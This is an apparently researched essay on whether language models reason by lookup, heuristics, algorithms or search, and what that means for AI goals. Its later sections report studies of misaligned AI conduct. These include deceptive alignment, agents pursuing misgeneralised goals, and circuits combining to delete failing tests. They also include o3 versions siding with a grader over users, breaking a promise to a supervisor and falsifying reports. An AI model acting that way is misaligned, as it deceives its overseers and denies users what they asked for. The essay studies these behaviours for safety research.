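Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy still dropped abruptly once the puzzles passed a certain difficulty. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the models use heuristics, because they would expect a model using a real algorithm to get worse gradually.

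Their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi gives a reason to doubt this. If a model gets each move right with probability p, it solves a puzzle with n disks with probability p^(2ⁿ − 1). With p = 0.999, that is 77% for eight disks, 36% for ten and 2% for twelve. The accuracy of a model that used the correct algorithm but made occasional slips would also collapse abruptly as disks were added.

But slips of this kind don't explain every failure. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested models on a puzzle called Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of checkers have to swap places. They gave each model the solution method and asked for one move at a time, in separate calls. The models almost never got most moves wrong, but they got a few wrong more than half the time, and these differed from model to model. GPT-5.2, on a low reasoning setting, never solved the puzzle with 15 checkers of each colour,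 even when a program chose each move by a vote among repeated answers. With 16 of each colour, the same procedure succeeded 96% of the time.

The model failed on the smaller puzzle but solved the larger one, so it was not applying the supplied rule equally well everywhere. Its errors look more like gaps in a set of learned patterns. Having the model write out its look-ahead corrected many of them. GPT-5.2 solved the 15-checker puzzle every time when it wrote out eight moves at a time and the program combined its overlapping predictions.

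The 2025 results do not apply to the newest models. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI attributes Apple's results to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and says in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that models from GPT-5.5 onwards "do not suffer from this issue". Reasoning models have also solved open problems in mathematics since the 2025 results.

### One stored strategy after another

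Reasoning models could get better results without searching. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati suggests in the same article that they perform "approximate retrieval", in which the text of a trace helps the model retrieve the right answer, much as mumbling to oneself can jog the memory. The text may not describe real steps. Supporters of the lookup view similarly think that a model tries one stored strategy after another and learns little from the ones that fail.

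Some traces fit this description. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed one of Apple's puzzles, it often settled on a wrong answer early and spent the rest of its trace on it. On easy puzzles, it often found the solution early and then explored wrong ones. *ARBOR* (2026), a method for finding errors in long traces, has categories for building on a hypothesis the model has already rejected, rechecking a result for no reason, and abandoning a hypothesis that could still work. A standard depth-first search doesn't build on rejected hypotheses because it keeps track of which branches have failed.

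Even a perfect record of failed branches may narrow the search very little. If each subtraction and division counts in only one direction, the Countdown example has 12 possible first steps and four possible second steps after each, or 48 combinations. The dead end after 6 × 7 rules out four of them.

A searcher learns more from a failure if it works out the cause. If a timetable fails because two classes need the same room at noon, moving a class at three o'clock can't fix it. *CORE* (2026) builds this kind of learning into a program that works with a language model. After a failure, the program records which decision has to change and which combination to avoid. With two Qwen models, it solved more problems with fewer checks than Tree of Thoughts, an earlier method that explores a tree of steps proposed by a language model. So failures contain useful information that a simpler search wastes,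 although this comparison doesn't show how much of it a model uses when it reasons alone.

Critics of the lookup view point out that people also run through familiar approaches until one works. Trying stored strategies in turn is still a search in the narrow sense, though an inefficient one, if the model checks each result against the goal and uses that check to choose its next step.

### Is the loop a search-based optimiser?

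People who answer yes treat the model and its text as a single system. The trace above contains candidates, a criterion and a choice based on it. The criterion is also easy to replace. If the prompt gave the target as 38 instead of 34, the first branch would succeed, because 42 − 4 = 38. Wentworth expected networks to contain a search procedure that accepts any objective, and a reasoning model seems to have one in its writing.

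People who answer no consider only the network. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an internal search and an objective represented within the system. Here the candidates are in the text and the target comes from the user, while each forward pass only predicts the next token. Given a different prompt, the same network might write a sonnet, and the number 34 would play no part.

Whether writing out its reasoning makes a language model a searcher depends partly on what we count as part of the system, which no experiment can settle. If the written checks really determine what the model does next, the loop of writing and checking clearly performs a search in the narrow sense. The case for calling the network itself a mesa-optimiser is weaker, because the search's objective doesn't have to be stored in the network. The network still needs a learned tendency to keep trying until a check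 succeeds, and reinforcement learning can strengthen that tendency for every objective at once.

### Do the written checks do any work?

A trace probably does not always show how a model reached its answer. Quanta Magazine describes experiments in which Kambhampati's group replaced correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones without making a model worse at a formal reasoning task. In another study, rows of dots worked as well as a readable chain of thought. A third study found that 30% to 60% of the steps in some open reasoning models' traces had very little effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a written rationale can mislead and is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting a model.

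These results don't show that written search is always an illusion. Dots give a model more positions at which to compute in parallel, but they can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first, so they add no depth. Xu and colleagues' experiments with star graphs suggest that a model still needs informative text to work through a long chain of dependent steps.

The evaluation may also happen before the model writes it down. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites studies in which probes could read a model's answer, or predict whether it would be right, before the trace was finished. The paper also examines how a confidence direction in a model's activations relates to backtracking. If low confidence inside the network causes a model to backtrack, a sentence like "that doesn't work" may report an evaluation the network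 has already computed.

Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, tested whether the steps a model writes match its internal activity. They had GPT-5 label eight kinds of step, such as recalling a formula, making a deduction or doing arithmetic, in traces from two Qwen models and a Gemma model. They then trained probes to recognise each kind from the model's internal activity. For Qwen3-8B, the probes scored 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.85 for a classifier that used only the words. The same word also produced different activity depending on the kind of step it appeared in.

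The internal activity therefore reflects the kind of step the model is writing, not only its choice of words. When Jeong and colleagues stopped the first token of a step from attending to the 30 tokens before it, the signal for that kind of step weakened, so earlier text helps produce the signal. They did not test whether the signal affects what the model writes next. They also left out backtracking and verification, the two operations that matter most for a search, because these can extend over several steps.

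## How far does each kind of mechanism carry beyond the training data?

Each step a reasoning model writes comes from a network that acquired its knowledge in training, no matter how the model arranges those steps. The four kinds of mechanism can produce the same answers to familiar questions, but they should behave differently when part of a question is new.

| Mechanism | Item absent from training | New combination of familiar parts | Longer problem | Changed rule |
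|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | No answer | No answer | No answer | No answer, or the old one if the key leaves out the change |
| Bag of heuristics | A guess based on similar items | Often right, if the usual rules of thumb still apply | Less accurate as length grows | Pulled towards the old answer |
| Fixed algorithm | Right, if it can take the item as input | Right | Right until it runs out of steps | The answer under the old rule |
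| Search | Right, if it can evaluate the item | Right | Right, but at a rapidly growing cost | Right, if the change reaches its criterion or its list of allowed moves |

No mechanism can work out an arbitrary fact that was absent from the training data, such as a stranger's phone number, so a network's failure to produce one is not evidence about how the network works.

### Is the learned mapping a limit?

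In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge argues that a chess program that searches can play arbitrarily well given only the rules and enough computing power. An amortised program has to be trained on millions of games, and its skill in unfamiliar positions depends entirely on how well its learned mapping generalises. Millidge thought that current networks almost certainly could not generalise arbitrarily far.

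Millidge gives one example of asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves a currently unsolved problem. The model learns which texts are likely, given the texts that exist now. The likely text here is someone's speculation about what such a book would contain, and better training only makes the model better at producing that speculation.

A commenter replied that any task can be described as learning a distribution, so calling a system amortised doesn't set a limit. The limits come from particular networks and training methods. Another commenter suggested that good generalisation comes from abstractions that a system can recombine. If a network has learned 1,000 procedures and can apply any three in a row, it can produce a billion sequences, and only a small fraction of them could have appeared in its training data. Millidge's limit would still hold, but it would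 exclude much less than it seems to.

So the important question is how freely a model can recombine what it has learned. With facts, the answer is often "not very".

### Facts that work in only one direction

Language models answer factual questions more accurately when more training documents mention both the subject and the answer, according to evidence cited in *Under the Influence* (2026), which tests methods for tracing answers back to training data. Models also get some questions right when researchers can find no such document. One explanation is that they guess a likely answer or draw on related facts, as a bag of heuristics would.

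A more revealing test is to ask for a known fact backwards. Berglund and colleagues did this in 2023 and called the failure they found the reversal curse. They trained models on invented statements such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The models could then say what Barrington had directed, but not who had directed the film. GPT-4 had a similar problem with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

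A fair test of reversal requires a question that the original fact answers. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping the two halves of "A is B" doesn't always give a valid statement. If Alice's husband is Bob, then Bob's wife is Alice, so the relation has to change along with the order. Models seem able to learn this change. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) separated the meaning of inverse relations from word order, and found that word order caused the reversal failures. Models also use such facts much more flexibly when the facts are in the prompt than when they were learned in training.

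*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) still found the reversal curse when it tested a small transformer trained from scratch and the open model Gemma-3 4B on four sets of invented facts. During training, the models saw many facts in both directions, which gave them plenty of examples of reversal, but they saw the test facts in only one direction. With ordinary next-token training, they answered almost none of the reversed questions correctly. A network that had learned a general rule for reversing facts would have applied it to the test facts too.

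Other training methods do much better. In one, the model is given a copy of a sentence with some words hidden and is trained to predict the full sentence. Gemma trained this way got 45% of the reversed questions about fictional celebrities right. BERT, an older kind of model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides, got 86.4%. When the researchers never hid the first name in a fact, neither model was trained to predict that name from the rest of the fact, and both scores fell to zero.

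The successful models could have learned a single fact that works both ways, or stored the reversed version as a second fact. To find out which, Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the activity inside the feed-forward layers when a model recalled the same fact forwards and backwards, and the two patterns were far apart. A probe also found nothing distinctive about the difference between a fact and its reverse. In Gemma, that difference resembled the one between two unrelated facts. We would expect this if the model stored the two versions separately, although the probe could detect only simple, linear relationships.

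So the cure made the models' store of facts bigger without making it more general. Changing the training data instead of the training method may work better. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) took this approach and raised a one-billion-parameter model from near zero to 50% on reversal tasks. The paper presents it as a way to encourage models to learn higher-level rules. All of these models are small, and large ones often see a common fact in both directions during training, which would hide the problem.

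### Chaining two facts

Some questions require a model to combine facts. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answered "Austin". The attribution graph showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not need this intermediate step. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

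The second step therefore accepts different inputs, which a table of complete answers could not do. But the graph also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so the model was using a memorised association and a two-step method at the same time.

A single forward pass can chain facts only if it retrieves them in the right order. Suppose a model has to identify a state and then recall its capital, but it identifies the state in layer 20 and looks up capitals in layers 10 to 15. By the time it identifies Texas, it has passed the layers that could supply "Austin", so it fails even though its weights store both facts.

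Mikita Balesni and colleagues tested chaining in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2025) by training Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, so that the models could not have memorised the combined answers. The models learned the individual facts but could not combine two of them without writing out the intermediate step. They could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one they had already learned. A model's ability to chain two facts therefore seems to depend on how it learned them, and success on the Dallas example doesn't show that it can chain every pair of facts it has learned.

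Writing down the intermediate answer solves the problem of order, because "Texas" becomes input to the next forward pass. Written reasoning can help even with single-step questions. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) took the facts Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned in its reasoning, removed those that only repeated the question or stated the answer, and gave the model the rest. These facts helped it answer even with its reasoning switched off. Recalling related facts apparently makes the right one easier to retrieve.

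### When the rules change

A model that has learned a general method should cope when told that one of the rules has changed. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and three other models on altered versions of familiar tasks. These included addition in base nine (where 5 + 6 is written 12), programming in a language that counts from one instead of zero, and chess with the knights and bishops swapped. The models usually did better than chance, but consistently worse than on the ordinary versions.

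Partial success on the altered tasks is closest to the prediction for heuristics in the table above. A strict lookup table would have no answers to those tasks, and a fully general method would do about as well on them as on the originals. But base-nine addition is also harder for people who know exactly how it works, so a lower score doesn't prove that a model lacks the general method.

Models have improved a great deal since then, partly because they now write out their reasoning and can apply an unfamiliar rule one step at a time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. Some require the model to manipulate symbols by a rule while ignoring their meaning, and others require it to follow instructions that go against what it would naturally write. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of all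 the questions correctly on a single attempt. Extra reasoning helped much more with text and symbols than with images. The tasks differ from those used in 2023, so the results don't measure how much of the old gap remains.

### Which training documents an answer depends on

Researchers can also investigate how a model generalises by checking which training documents its answers depend on. A retrieved answer should depend heavily on documents that contain it, whereas if the model applies a procedure, the same documents should matter for many different questions.

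Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this on two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The obvious experiment would be to remove one document, train the model again and see what changes, but nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents. They instead estimated each document's influence on an answer with the formula

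influence(x) = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x)

Here ∇L(x) describes how the model's error on document x changes with its parameters, and H describes how the error over all the training data curves around the current parameter values. The product −H⁻¹∇L(x) estimates how the parameters would shift if document x counted slightly more in training. Multiplying this shift by ∇f gives the estimated change in the log-probability of the answer.

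They applied this to 5 million documents sampled from the training data, with 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions for each model. The reasoning questions were simple mathematics: two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line between two points, and equations such as 3x + 2 = 14. The models wrote out their steps.

| Share of questions whose answer was in the 500 most influential documents | 7-billion model | 35-billion model |
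|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions | 7.4% | 0% |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found documents in the sample that contained answers to some of the steps, but these documents were not among the most influential.

Documents that influenced answers to one slope question also tended to influence answers to others with different numbers. Many of these documents explained how to calculate a slope, in a formula or in computer code. Such documents were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. Factual questions mostly depended on different documents. To check whether similar wording explained the overlap between slope questions, the researchers tried similarly worded questions that needed no reasoning, and these mostly lacked the shared influences.

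Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models reason by combining procedures from many documents rather than by retrieval. They acknowledge that the models might instead depend on rare documents missing from the sample, which covered only 2.5 billion tokens. They think this is unlikely for sums with small numbers, and the evidence supports them because some arithmetic steps were in the sample but were not influential.

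The method is less certain. *Under the Influence* notes that earlier researchers found that surface features of the text, rather than its meaning, drove influence scores, and that one such method was worse than an ordinary keyword search at finding documents that state a given fact. Ruis and colleagues also found that some of the similarity between reasoning questions came from how the steps were laid out. And a shared influence doesn't identify the mechanism inside the network, since a page of worked examples could teach a model an exact algorithm or strengthen many small rules that happen to be useful for calculating slopes.

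### Removing memorised text

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed much of what OLMo-2 7B had memorised to see which abilities it would lose. OLMo-2 7B is an open model whose training data are public.

The method relies on the same kind of curvature as the influence formula. Curvature is high in a direction if a small change to the parameters in that direction makes the model's predictions much worse. Average curvature is high for directions that the model uses for many texts. It is low for a direction used for only one memorised passage, because that direction may be very important for the passage but makes no difference to other texts.

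The researchers split the matrices in three of the later feed-forward layers into components and removed those with the lowest average curvature. This reduced the share of a set of memorised passages that the model could recite exactly from 99.9% to 3.4%. They then compared the edited model's scores on other tasks with those of the original model.

| Type of task | Share of original performance kept |
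|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The reasoning tests included questions about an invented language, similar to pig Latin, whose rules were given in the prompt. These questions are a good test of whether a model can follow new rules, because it can't answer them from memory.

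The damage to arithmetic could be very specific. In one problem, the model had to find the total number of sheep in three cities. The edited model wrote exactly the same reasoning as the original, with 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but gave the sum as 220 instead of 260. It could still work out the steps for solving the problem but could no longer do the final addition.

The loss of accuracy also varied by kind of fact. The model lost almost no accuracy on common kinds, such as the largest city in a country, but its accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%. Widely repeated facts may therefore rely on more general parts of the network than rare ones do.

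The removed components might include precise machinery that the model uses only for numbers, such as a circuit that adds with sines and cosines, so Merullo and colleagues don't conclude that the model memorises arithmetic and reasons about logic. A specialised algorithm and a collection of memorised sums could both have low average curvature, because most text doesn't involve either. The researchers also chose how much to remove by balancing the loss of memorised text against the model's general performance. That would help preserve its abilities overall, but it doesn't explain why logic survived so much better than arithmetic.

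### New theorems and easy questions

In October 2026, AI systems solved a problem whose answer could not have been in their training data. The problem, called 3-SAT, is to find out whether each variable can be set to true or false so that every condition in a list is satisfied. Each condition involves at most three variables, such as "a is true, or b is true, or c is false". With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible settings, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables.

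Cleverer methods than trying every choice have existed for decades, but their running time still grew exponentially. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the worst-case time must grow this way (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*), and many other results assumed it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) proved it false with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. An exponent of n / log n would be one example. The algorithm also counts how many choices satisfy the conditions, which is a harder problem. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with no human input, and the proof has been formalised in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

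OpenAI independently obtained a similar result. Neither is likely to speed up software soon. The theorem is new, but Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory.

The result rules out the idea that a language model can only return stored answers, but the model could still be drawing on a store of smaller pieces. The references in Anthropic's paper range from earlier work on satisfiability to the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system, so the model may have combined known techniques in a way nobody had tried. That would be the kind of recombination Millidge's critics had in mind.

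The discovery is also weak evidence about what happens in a single forward pass. The model wrote 14 million tokens, about as much text as a hundred novels, and Anthropic doesn't describe how the model used them. With that much writing, a model can try an idea, find the flaw and start again thousands of times. Even if most of its ideas are bad, it can succeed as long as it recognises a good one. Millidge described written reasoning as a basic form of direct optimisation, so the proof is compatible with a limit on what the learned mapping can do alone. But it shows that such a limit wouldn't apply to the whole system, which makes the example of the textbook from 2100 much less persuasive.

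A month later, Kelly and colleagues published their test of easy questions. One question showed a neon sign and asked for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another asked how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture had no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. Given several attempts, the five best models could solve every group, but on average they answered all four variants correctly on every attempt in 85.8% of the groups.

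Part of this drop is simple arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with each answer independent, gets four in a row right only 89% of the time. The researchers also deliberately chose questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the results overstate how often models fail at easy tasks. But the models succeeded on other attempts, so they had the necessary ability and didn't always use it.

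Images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Counting mugs in a picture, unlike proving a theorem about 3-SAT, requires a model to interpret an image. A model that miscounts the mugs may have misread the picture, in which case even good reasoning will lead to a wrong answer.

A mathematician using a model also needs only one correct proof and can discard the failed attempts, whereas someone using it to read labels needs it to be right every time. The same model can therefore be excellent at research and unreliable at a simple routine task.

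### From one task to another

These results make it hard to predict a model's behaviour from a mechanism found on one task. Claude 3.5 Haiku has both a direct route from Dallas to Austin and one through Texas, an example of the mix of crude and sophisticated mechanisms that Beckmann and Queloz describe. Someone who found only the direct route would expect the model to fail on cities it had rarely read about, while someone who found only the route through Texas would expect it to succeed on every city whose state it knew.

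Even if we fully understood how models reason and how they retrieve, we would still not know which process has more influence on the answer to a new question. *Reasoning or Retrieval?* (2025) studies what determines their relative strength in a reasoning model's answers. A model can also compute the right answer internally and then override it, as happened in the chess network Leela.

A bad method for one task is poor evidence about how a model handles others. A model that adds two-digit numbers by combining a rough estimate with a memorised last digit may still prove a theorem, because it can write out the calculation or use different circuits.

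Performance on one task is a better basis for forecasting performance on another if the model uses the same component for both. For example, a fault in Claude 3.5 Haiku's feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 should cause errors in astronomical tables and journal references as well as in plain sums, but it would give no reason to expect errors in questions about state capitals. To make such a forecast for a new task, researchers would first have to examine the model's internal activity during that task or a very similar one.

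## What would internal search mean for a model's goals?

Safety researchers became interested in internal search mainly because they feared a model that carries out the wrong task well. This is different from doing the right task badly, as when a model miscounts coffee mugs.

Suppose a company trains a route planner in a city where the shortest route is always the quickest, then uses it in a city with traffic jams. If the planner is a bag of heuristics, some will still help and others won't, so its routes will probably get worse in various ways. If it searches for the shortest route, it will find that route as well as it did before, even when traffic makes it slow. Training could not have exposed the problem, because the shortest route was always the quickest there.

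Hubinger and colleagues also described a worse possibility, deceptive alignment. A system that had a goal that extended beyond its training, and could detect that it was being trained, might behave as its developers wanted only until they could no longer change it.

### An agent that ran past the coin

The best-known case of a trained network pursuing the wrong goal comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and rewarded them only for reaching it. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

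Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. They think this could be more dangerous than a loss of ability, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can bring about outcomes that an incompetent one never would.

The agent might have learned to run to the right, or to head for the wall where the coin used to be. To find out which, the researchers made the end wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it reached it. The critic, a separate part of the network that estimates future reward and guides the agent's training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. So the agent's policy had learned to run right while the critic had learned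 to value reaching the wall, although both were trained on the same rewards for getting the coin.

The agent might compare several paths and pick the one that gets furthest right, or it might have a few reflexes, such as moving right and jumping at gaps. Both would take it past the coin and through the wall, so this behaviour doesn't show that the agent searches. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralisation can occur without mesa-optimisation, and that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

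Their formal definition is also based on behaviour. An agent counts as goal-directed if its path is better predicted by assuming that it pursues some goal than by assuming that it follows an arbitrary rule for acting. In a small grid maze, a path to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while a path that got stuck when the starting point moved had a probability of 0.07. But a fixed rule that produced the first path would also get 0.9999, because the calculation uses only the path.

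In CoinRun, more varied training largely solves the problem. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level, and its agent could find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that another agent learned to pursue the coin through further training on the altered levels without reward information.

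### Could training correct the circuits one by one?

Some people who think of language models as huge stores of shallow circuits are optimistic about alignment. They argue that no single circuit is deep enough to pursue a goal, so nothing in the model works against its developers. Ordinary safety training rewards good answers and penalises bad ones, which strengthens some circuits and weakens or deletes others. On this view, enough training could correct nearly all the harmful circuits, so aligning a model would mostly depend on how much computation developers were willing to use.

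One version of the argument includes a guess, described there as extremely speculative, that a model with a trillion parameters holds fewer than a quadrillion circuits, which is a large but finite number to check.

The main objection is that correcting circuits individually may not correct what they do together. One circuit might find the file that contains a program's tests, another might edit files, and a third might detect that a failing test is blocking the task. All three are useful to a programmer, but used in sequence they can also delete the test. A trillion circuits would form about 5 × 10²³ pairs, and training can cover only a tiny fraction of them. It is also unclear what it would mean to align a circuit that adds two digits or recalls a capital city.

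Training adjusts a circuit only on inputs that activate it, so a correction may hold only for similar inputs. Evidence on unlearning also suggests this, since most methods appeared to hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it. Even if the shallow-circuits view is right about how models work, it may therefore give little assurance about how they will behave in unfamiliar situations.

### Could someone change the target of a search?

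Wentworth drew a different optimistic conclusion in 2022, in a proposal called "retarget the search". If a network contains a general search procedure that takes its objective as an input, researchers could find where that input is stored and replace it with the objective they want, whatever objective training had produced. They would still have to decide what the new objective should be and find it among the model's concepts, which Wentworth regards as the hard part.

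Critics reply that the objective may not be in one place. A network with limited computation can't evaluate many plans, so most of the optimisation happens in choosing which plans to consider. Picking the best of ten plans contributes about 3.3 bits of optimisation, in the sense Hubinger and colleagues used, and picking the best of a million contributes about 20. If a route planner has learned to propose only motorway routes, changing its criterion from speed to scenery will make it pick the most scenic motorway route, even when smaller roads are more scenic.

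Subgoals cause a similar problem. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent received a reward for every chest it opened, and each chest required a key. Keys were scarce in training. When they became plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chests, though it needed only about half. An engineer who replaced the goal "open chests" in such an agent might leave its tendency to collect keys unchanged.

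Wentworth argues that a general search calls itself on subproblems, so engineers need to change only the outermost call and the calls on subproblems will change to match. People seem to work this way. The same employee can plan how to find housing for 13 people in two days or how to ship books abroad by Christmas. One critic accepted that retargeting might work on a network built like this, but expected real systems to be closely fitted to their training, with search playing a minor part. Wentworth concedes that people mostly act from habit.

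The networks examined so far contain little that this proposal could use. The Sokoban network has no stored measure of length to replace. Researchers have changed the word a model planned to end a couplet with, but that word is not a criterion for choosing between options. The only objective that is easy to replace is the one in a reasoning model's prompt, but the model may not pursue it.

### Is search the more dangerous of the two?

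In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vendrov suggests that a system that uses search is more likely to generalise in a catastrophically wrong way than an equally capable system that uses thermostat-like control. Vendrov is unsure how true this is, and thinks that both could be lethal in a sufficiently capable system.

A flaw in a model's goal may matter more if the model searches, because a search optimises for a single criterion and will find whatever flaw that criterion has. Heuristics that respond to different things are less likely to share one flaw. But CoinRun suggests that a network may need only simple mechanisms to pursue the wrong goal competently. No experiment has compared a network that searches with an equally capable one that doesn't.

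Vendrov also questions whether a system that is easy to read is easy to predict. One simple rule halves a whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Repeating this rule from 26 reaches 1 in ten steps, but from 27 it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. A simple search with a simple objective could be just as hard to predict, while a messy collection of heuristics might behave much the same from one input to the next.

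### Learning what the grader wants

Evidence from 2026 concerns a wrong goal that is much harder to expose than "run to the right". During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's answers. The model might learn to do what its users want or to do whatever the grader rewards. Both goals produce the same answers as long as the grader rewards what users want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To change those beliefs, they trained models further on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks. They didn't just state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve it or realise it was a test.

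For example, Python programmers can build a list with a loop or with a shorter form called a comprehension. One copy of a model read that the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops, while another copy read the reverse. The researchers then measured

gap = R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions)

where R is how often the model writes comprehensions. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The documents have to set the two against each other because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too. As a check, the researchers trained three models to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right one, though it often failed for the model trained to please users.

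They then tested four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The model's tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew during the run. Its preferences between the other parties changed much less.

In the most worrying test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool it needed to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

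| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Told the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Before it had read any documents, the late version already broke its promise about as often as in the 87% case, so the documents did not teach it to lie. It mostly stopped lying when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar pattern.

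These results are from one training run, and the growth was weaker or uncertain on some of the coding tests. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 as part of a training course, but the effect did not appear. Reinforcement learning can apparently increase reward-seeking, but doesn't always.

### Why varied training may not help

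Moving the coin worked because it separated the coin from the end of the level. Developers can't separate the grader from the reward in the same way, because the grader gives the reward. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score well no matter how varied the tasks are.

More variety might even make reward-seeking more likely. *Physics of RL* proposes this hypothesis and supports it with a toy mathematical model, in which enough variety makes reward-seeking prevail even if it starts out very rare.

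Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at one task. Training can reinforce a trick specific to that task up to 1,000 times. If the model instead spreads those attempts evenly across 100 tasks, training can reinforce each task-specific trick at most ten times. A general strategy, such as working out what is being graded and doing that, can still be reinforced up to 1,000 times, provided that what the model learns on one task carries over to the others. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common, which should help researchers test arguments like this one.

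The same argument also favours "work out what the user wants and do that", which is just as general. That goal scores worse only where the grader rewards something the user doesn't want, so better graders would help. Developers can also reduce the conflict by explicitly permitting a shortcut during training, so that a model that takes it is still following instructions. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motivations that can achieve the best possible score in training, and considers it "far from certain" that any of them will arise.

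### A general strategy without a search

A model can seek reward without being a search-based optimiser. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) describes models in terms of computations that influence their actions and that particular contexts can activate. One example is a rule that makes a robot grab trash whenever it recognises some near the centre of its view. A reward-seeking model could follow a rule of the same form, "if there is a sign of what the grader wants, do it", which applies to almost any task and doesn't require the model to compare plans.

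*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a companion post, describes a case in which a user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered "4". It had to notice what the grader rewarded and put that ahead of the user's request, but it didn't need to generate several numbers and score them. On harder tasks, a model could combine the same rule of favouring what the grader rewards with its ordinary programming or writing skills, or with a search in its written reasoning.

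A model can also cheat without seeking reward in this sense. A model that has only learned to skip difficult tests may do so without representing a grader, in which case changing its beliefs about the grader should have little effect on its behaviour.

Researchers can therefore look for a representation of the grader without first settling whether the model searches. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work of this kind on Claude Fable 5. Probes could distinguish environments that were easier to exploit from harder ones, and the distinction grew during training. When Anthropic steered the model's activity away from its representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.
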